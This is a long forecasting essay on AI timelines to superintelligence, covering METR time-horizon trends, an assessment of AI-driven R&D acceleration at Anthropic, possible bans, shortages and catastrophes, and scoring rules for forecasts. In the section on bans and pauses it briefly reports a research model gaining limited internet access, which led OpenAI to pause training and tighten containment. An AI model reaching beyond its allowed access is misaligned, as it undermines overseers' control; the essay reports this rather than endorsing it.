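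Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon used to double about every 210 days, but that doubling took about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, described growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so growth hasn't slowed yet.

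At this rate the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) in the fall of 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a year of work in mid-2030.

It's much less clear what a one-year horizon would mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they don't know which horizon, if any finite one, would let a company do without human programmers. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth while models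 were passing through the easy range may have come from the choice of tasks, but that can't explain the growth of 2026, when the best models were already well past that range.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's internal records of how AI performs at the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours rather than 27 hours.

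A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and dates extrapolated from benchmarks will be far too early, though four months is a short period to judge from.

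Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, because they have a better idea of the level at which the company could do without its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a level of 20 for full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to double about 4.2 times to go from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put full automation in May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain, and he treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would make the initial gain 25 times smaller but delay full automation by only about two years, to the spring of 2030, as long as the doubling time is right.

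### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main reason forecasts changed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use between August 12 and October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR staff free use of its models.

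METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

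Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the scores of unreleased models now rule out the view that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. One could argue for that view from the public models alone.

METR also guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. This number matters most for the forecasts, because better AI can speed up research further. It's also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, though METR did say where its conclusions depended on redacted material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration, and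 that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Better software takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates,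 with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers have sped up roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about twelvefold in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. He had earlier used a speedup of seven to explain the acceleration, and then worked out what it implied. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

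software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With these exponents, making labor seven times as effective is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then be willing to lose up to 91% of its experiment compute to keep its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. With the same exponents, that implies a speedup of only (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.3. That figure leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, and OpenAI isn't Anthropic, but 1.3 is far below 12.

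Tadepalli thinks much of the rest is explained by experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more experiment compute, so it has probably grown faster than usual. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that accounting for this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

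The distinction between AI labor and computing power for experiments matters for 2027, even though the extra experiments are arguably due partly to AI, since they wouldn't have been worth running without it. AI labor can improve itself, whereas more computing power requires chips and money, and a company that has doubled the share of its computing power used for experiments can't keep doubling it for long.

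### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

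Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as saying that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then forecast SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of its research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
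| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of runaway software progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods draw on data from one company over about a year. An error in that data would shift several of the dates together. Davidson's model also assumes that software progress speeds up further software progress without extra hardware, which is disputed.

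The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the unknown quantities. The group kept only the futures in which, by November 2026, AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In those, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the futures that remain.

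All the forecasters in the group now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November at under 4%. A 4% event should lower trust in a model, though it doesn't prove the model wrong. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given this speedup a 20% chance. After seeing the speedup, they should raise their estimate that the model is badly wrong to 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04), or about 56%.

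Filtering doesn't repair such a model, because it bases the forecast on the small fraction of simulated futures that happened to fit METR's estimate, and the mechanisms in those may be wrong too. The group looked for the reason its model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. The surprise is also some evidence that METR's estimate is too high, and a filter that assumes the estimate is correct can't account for that.

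The model's forecast was too low, so it doesn't support the claim that the group always exaggerates. During 2026, the group also moved its other forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and then to November 2027 in August. The ranges around such dates are wide. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that automated coding would come after October 2070.

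### What other people concluded

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows AI down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That level of capability is more demanding than SAR, so his forecast isn't far from the AI Futures Project's.

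Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030. His forecast is about where AI research is heading, not what today's models can do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still thinks so, and considers it a mistake to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs.

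Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He notes that in an exponential process, a small change in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimate the chance that runaway progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%, which they agreed isn't a huge difference. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. A forecaster can think very early arrival is a serious risk and still expect to wait more than a decade.

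### From AI research to everything else

Getting from SAR to superintelligence requires research to stay fast and its results to reach every field. The METR report provides some information about the speed of research but almost none about whether the results would reach every field.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback between AI and AI research into three steps. Better AI does more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labor than he had believed. The doubling of the pace also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labor nearly worthless, though a shortage could still become a serious constraint later. He concludes that accelerating progress "could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects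 automating AI research to make it two to three times as fast.

Most of the disagreement is about the second requirement. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI may automate AI research soon. They doubt that this would quickly lead to TED-AI, because learning to manage a hospital or negotiate a treaty may take data that nobody can collect inside a data center. Evidence that AI research is speeding up shouldn't change their minds about that, and Tadepalli is right that METR's report contains only that kind of evidence.

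The argument for a quick transition is that a huge number of fast AI researchers would presumably work on how to learn from less data. People learn to manage hospitals from one career's worth of experience, so this is possible. The counterargument is that the AI researchers would still have to test their methods, and in many fields it takes years to find out whether a decision was good.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. Much of their argument is that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. That matters a lot for the economy but very little for whether superintelligence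 will exist by 2115, because one system in a laboratory would count. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks matters for both.

Some of METR's new results support them. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is a reason to doubt both SAR in 2027 and the step after it. But AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, even though no program can check most of its freelance projects. The chasm can grow while AI improves on both sides of it, and for 2115 it matters more whether AI keeps improving at open-ended work at all.

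A few observations would settle much of this:

- **Month-long research projects.** In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Supposing that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups, although it would hardly move the experts.
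- **The true speedup of researchers.** Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying employees who understand exactly what the question means. Asking what they would give up to keep their AI, as OpenAI did, seems better than asking for a multiple.
- **Progress in fields with slow feedback, once AI does most AI research.** If AI began to beat top experts at management, diplomacy or running a clinical trial within a year or two of SAR, research ability would clearly carry over. If SAR had existed for ten years and AI was still mediocre at these things, Tadepalli's skeptics would have been right.

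The last observation is the decisive one, but nobody can make it before SAR exists. Until then, the best substitute is to watch whether models' scores rise on open-ended work that companies haven't specifically trained them to do.

### What the near dates mean for 2115

If 2027 ends without SAR, that should have only a small effect on a forecast for the century, though many people will say that the forecasters were wrong about superintelligence. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2115. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, 70 of every 100 cases remain, and it arrives by 2115 in 50 of them, so the chance falls from 80% to 71%. If they had given it only a 5% chance by the end of 2028, the chance for 2115 would fall to 79%. If AI is completing month-long projects by the end of 2028, the chance for 2115 should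 probably go up instead.

A lasting stall would be stronger evidence. Companies might spend heavily for the next fifteen years, try many new ideas, and get no improvement on open-ended work. If such a stall is five times as likely in futures without superintelligence by 2115 as in futures with it, the odds of superintelligence by then fall from 80:20 to 16:20, and the probability falls from 80% to 44%. A stall caused by a funding collapse or a pause would be weaker evidence, because researchers could resume the work later.

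The near-term forecasts also set a minimum for the century, since anything that arrives before 2029 has arrived before 2115. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% must put the probability by 2115 at 50% or more, unless they see less than a 37.5% chance of arrival in the 87 years after 2028 if it hasn't happened by then. Someone who thinks Erdil's estimate is ten times too high should still put the probability by 2115 at 2% or more.

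## What could keep superintelligent AI from existing through 2115?

Most forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A forecast for 2115 has to allow for a deliberate slowdown, shortages of what AI needs, and a disaster that ends the research. To prevent superintelligence through 2115, an obstacle has to last most of the 89 years. It also has to apply everywhere, because superintelligent AI would exist even if only one laboratory had one system.

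### Shortages of chips, power and money

AI can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to invest 75% more in 2026. If their spending kept growing by 75% a year, it would roughly equal the world's present economic output by 2035.

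Chip supply may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. The computing power used in leading runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the installed total was growing only 2.3-fold. At those rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years.

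Shortages are already slowing data center construction. The International Energy Agency lists gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and grid connections among the bottlenecks. Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that developers added 25 gigawatts of planned data centers in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Epoch AI still found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It expects human-written text to become scarce, but thinks images, video and AI-generated data can make up for the shortage.

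In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. From 2019 to 2025, computing power and METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, both grew at steady exponential rates. The researchers assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power, and that extra researchers make no difference. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then halve that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's plans, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028, they calculated that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI able to do them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. These dates are too late if METR's newer, faster trend continues, and the model leaves out any speedup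 from AI doing research. Even a seven-year delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2115.

In this model, progress stops completely only if computing power stops growing. Even growth of 10% a year would multiply computing power almost 5,000 times by 2115. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient, and that solar power collected on Earth could supply AI with about 100,000 times as much energy as it uses today. They think better software could add another factor of 10 trillion. They call these estimates rough, but even if they are wrong by a factor of a thousand, there is still a lot of room for growth.

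By one estimate, the brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. AI companies already train models with more operations than that, so it's hard to argue that human-level AI needs more computing power than the world can supply. Even if chip production never grew again, researchers would have 89 years to find better ways to use the chips.

A loss of interest is harder to rule out. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, because governments stopped thinking it was worth the money. AI research lost much of its funding in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. For a loss of interest to prevent superintelligence through 2115, investors and governments would have to stay uninterested for decades while computing got cheaper. That might happen if AI stopped improving at open-ended work and nobody could figure out why. Progress would then depend on finding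 a new idea, and forecasters have little besides base rates for estimating how long that would take.

### Bans and pauses

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most sweeping American proposal for a halt. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would apply well before AI met Bostrom's definition. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a superintelligence destroyed this way would still count as having existed for the 2115 question.

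The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. An American ban also wouldn't stop development elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, to hold for only a couple of years before someone else catches up.

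OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. Training resumed under stricter containment, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. These pauses are weak evidence that anyone would stop for decades, because OpenAI had specific problems to fix and strong reasons to resume afterwards.

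Many people want a longer halt. The Future of Life Institute lists about 134,000 signatures on the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. But the statement allows the prohibition to end once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, so a person could sign it and still expect superintelligence by 2115.

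Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored buildings. The halt might last decades.

The draft also bans research on better training methods, because limits on chips alone wouldn't stay effective. The computing power needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. After ten more years at that rate, a permitted training run would achieve as much as a run 59,000 times larger does today. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, which is the draft's limit, so a good enough method might produce human-level AI without exceeding it.

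Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, in late 2025. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people *use* existing models, which is far more intrusive. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has started to do much of that research work.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop, which he thinks could delay such AI by 20 to 50 years. Some kind of government intervention is more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would block the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, though the blocked system would still exist.

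### Technologies that people chose not to build

People have sometimes held back from technologies they could have gained a lot from, because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Such cases are evidence against the argument that AI is too valuable for any ban to hold. The research group AI Impacts calls them "resisted technological temptations". *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published by the group, discusses three. Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and Italy banned them. Ethics boards seldom allow human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and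 none took place for Covid until several vaccines had already been approved.

So people do sometimes give up enormous benefits. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about the comparison is that it's unclear who could have collected the money from these technologies, whereas AI companies expect to collect much of the money from AI themselves. Two of the three technologies also exist, so if the question had been whether anyone anywhere would use them, the answer would be yes. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

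A ban on superintelligence has to meet that stricter standard. The table lists five attempts to stop something everywhere and how long it took for someone to do it anyway.

| What people tried to prevent | Since | First known case | Years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a human baby | 1997, after Dolly the sheep | None confirmed | 29 |
| Babies with edited genes | 2015, when scientists at a summit called it irresponsible | Twins in China, 2018 | 3 |
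| Biological weapons programs | 1975, when the treaty took effect | Secret Soviet program, already running | 0 |
| More countries with nuclear weapons | 1970, when the treaty took effect | India's test, 1974 | 4 |
| Military bases on the Moon | 1967 treaty | None | 59 |

That makes three failures in 95 years, or about 3% a year. Without the Moon bases, which hardly anyone wanted, it is three in 36 years, or about 8% a year. Five hand-picked cases can't give a precise rate, but they suggest that a ban on something people want is likely to fail within a few decades. The nuclear treaty probably did a lot of good, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But India never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. A ban on superintelligence would fail if even one such country built it.

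Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban on cloning people has held for 29 years without a global treaty. Scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018, so human cloning doesn't look far out of reach. But the incentive to build superintelligence is stronger, because the first country to build it might expect to dominate the world, whereas someone who cloned a baby would gain little except disgrace.

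An AI ban would be much easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, but training a leading model currently takes thousands of specialized chips from a handful of suppliers. Governments might also want to keep the ban. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It should race if its rival is racing, but probably hold back if its rival is holding back. That incentive lasts only while both governments believe the risk is that high. A single leader who dismisses the risk, or suspects the rival of cheating, could end the agreement.

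### How long a ban would have to last

If a ban began today and had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting through 2115, since 0.98^89 ≈ 0.17. With a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, it would have about a 64% chance of lasting that long, and with the 3% suggested by the table, about 6%. For an even chance of lasting through 2115, the yearly chance of failure would have to stay below about 0.8%.

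The yearly chance of a ban failing probably wouldn't be constant. A taboo can get stronger with age, but an AI ban also gets harder to enforce as chips spread and training methods improve. If the chance of failure started at 0.5% and rose by 0.05 percentage points a year, the ban would have only about a 9% chance of lasting to 2115.

Superintelligence might not arrive as soon as a ban ends, because researchers would have to restart the work, possibly without a generation of experts and with fewer chip factories. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of ending each year, and that after it ends, superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year. In 17 of 100 such futures, the ban is still in force in 2115. In another 10, the ban has ended but superintelligence hasn't arrived. Superintelligence arrives by 2115 in the other 73. The ban in this example is quite likely to end before 2115, but it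 still prevents superintelligence through that year about a quarter of the time.

### A catastrophe that ends the research

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Assuming AI advances rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10% chance of one from AI. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

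Most of this probability shouldn't count as a chance that superintelligence never arrives, because if a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, superintelligence already exists. A catastrophe can prevent superintelligence only if it happens first, whether the cause is a virus, a nuclear war or a weaker AI.

A catastrophe of this size would also probably delay superintelligent AI rather than prevent it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350, and about a century later Gutenberg was printing books. If 10% of people died today, more than seven billion would be left, along with nearly everything anyone has written about AI. The survivors might lose the few factories that make advanced chips and need decades to replace them. A 30-year delay starting in 2050 would still leave 35 years before 2115, but one starting in 2095 would rule out superintelligence by 2115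 if it hadn't already arrived.

Only extinction or a very deep collapse would keep everyone from trying again for most of a century. In 2022, superforecasters attributed about 0.4 points of their 1% extinction risk to AI, and experts about half of their 6%, which leaves roughly 0.6% to 3% for other causes. Alexander is much gloomier. He guesses that during a 30-year pause, people would have a 5% chance of destroying themselves with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. At the same rate, that combined 15% would rise to about 38% by 2115. He calls his guesses "fake numbers", and they are hard to reconcile with the forecasters' figures. A few percent seems more reasonable, including some allowance for collapses short of extinction.

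### Putting the possibilities together

Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2045, but he notes in a footnote that this assumes no nuclear war and no international pause. He puts the chance of a pause at 40%, so his overall probability must be lower than 75%. Ignoring war, it would be 0.6 × 75% = 45% if every pause began before such AI arrived and delayed it past 2045. Some pauses would start too late or end too early to matter, so the right number is somewhere between 45% and 75%.

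The possibility of a pause calls for a much smaller correction to a forecast for 2115 than to one for 2045. A 50-year pause that began in 2035 would still be in force in 2045, but it would end in 2085, 30 years before 2115.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes that AI development isn't paused, though Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, the forecast wouldn't be tested. Anyone who quotes the date without the condition is also predicting that governments and companies will ignore the advice.

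To get an overall probability, a forecaster can divide the future into branches that can't overlap, and multiply the chance of each branch by the chance of arrival within it. The inputs here are only for illustration:

| Branch | Chance of branch | Chance of arrival by 2115 in that branch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe permanently ends advanced research first | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| No such catastrophe, but a worldwide halt begins first | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
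| Neither | 72% | 85% | 61.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 79% |

Each future belongs to exactly one row. A future in which a war permanently ends research during a ban counts only in the first row. Shortages, lost funding, missing ideas and the chance that superintelligence is impossible are why the last row has 85% instead of 100%, so they don't get their own row. They also lower the 70%, since they could still prevent superintelligence after a halt ended.

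Lowering a forecast for an obstacle it already includes counts that obstacle twice. The expert panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 was unconditional, so the panelists should already have allowed for bans, wars and shortages. Cutting it by another 10% for a possible ban would be a mistake. But the AI researchers who were asked about machines doing every task had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecast needs to be adjusted for catastrophes.

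The branches also affect each other's probabilities. Slow progress gives governments more time to agree on a halt, although they may see less need for one. A long halt leaves more years in which a war or a pandemic could happen before superintelligence arrives. Someone who raises the chance of a halt from 25% to 50% should therefore also raise the 3% in the first row a little.

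## How can a forecast for 2115 be judged before 2115?

If superintelligent AI arrives in 2040, we can grade today's forecasts that year. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2115, we can't grade them until 2116, when nearly everyone who made them will be dead. But we can already calculate how badly each forecast would score if it turned out to be wrong, and check whether the same forecasters' shorter-term predictions have been right.

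### Scoring a single forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. A lower score is better under both rules.

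| Forecast for 2115 | Brier score if it arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it arrives | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.3 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits |
| One in a million | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 19.9 bits | Almost 0 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if someone believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, their expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

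Each extra bit means the forecaster gave half as much probability to what happened. If superintelligence arrives, a forecaster who said one in a million scores 17.6 bits worse than a forecaster who said 20%, because 20% is 200,000 times as large. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster who said one in a million scores only 0.32 bits better. One in a million therefore has a better expected log score than 20% only if the true chance is below about 1.8%.

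The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from a forecast of one in a million. Even if superintelligence arrives, their Brier scores differ by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas their log scores differ by 13.3 bits. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, therefore suggest logarithmic scoring for rare disasters, because it heavily penalizes forecasters who miss them. But one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, and a forecast of exactly 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

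If superintelligence doesn't arrive, the two forecasts will score almost the same under either rule. Telling them apart would take about 300 comparable questions, because if each event had a 1% chance, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them happened.

### What forecasters expected by now

Many of the people who gave probabilities for 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve. The totals in the last row are calculated from these probabilities.

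| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Total log score | 9.0 bits | 15.0 bits |

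The superforecasters did 6 bits worse than the experts, so the experts gave this set of results about 64 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who got that wrong would probably miss all four. The gap is therefore not the strong evidence it would be if the questions were independent.

The expert panel that the institute has surveyed since 2025 made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A commenter pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so the exact figure shouldn't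 be taken too seriously.) In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. The institute notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems are harder to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The forecast's log score is 0.7 bits, which is quite good, because the experts thought the event more likely than not. But they were wrong about the timing, because a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, so a solution in the first year should have been a big surprise.

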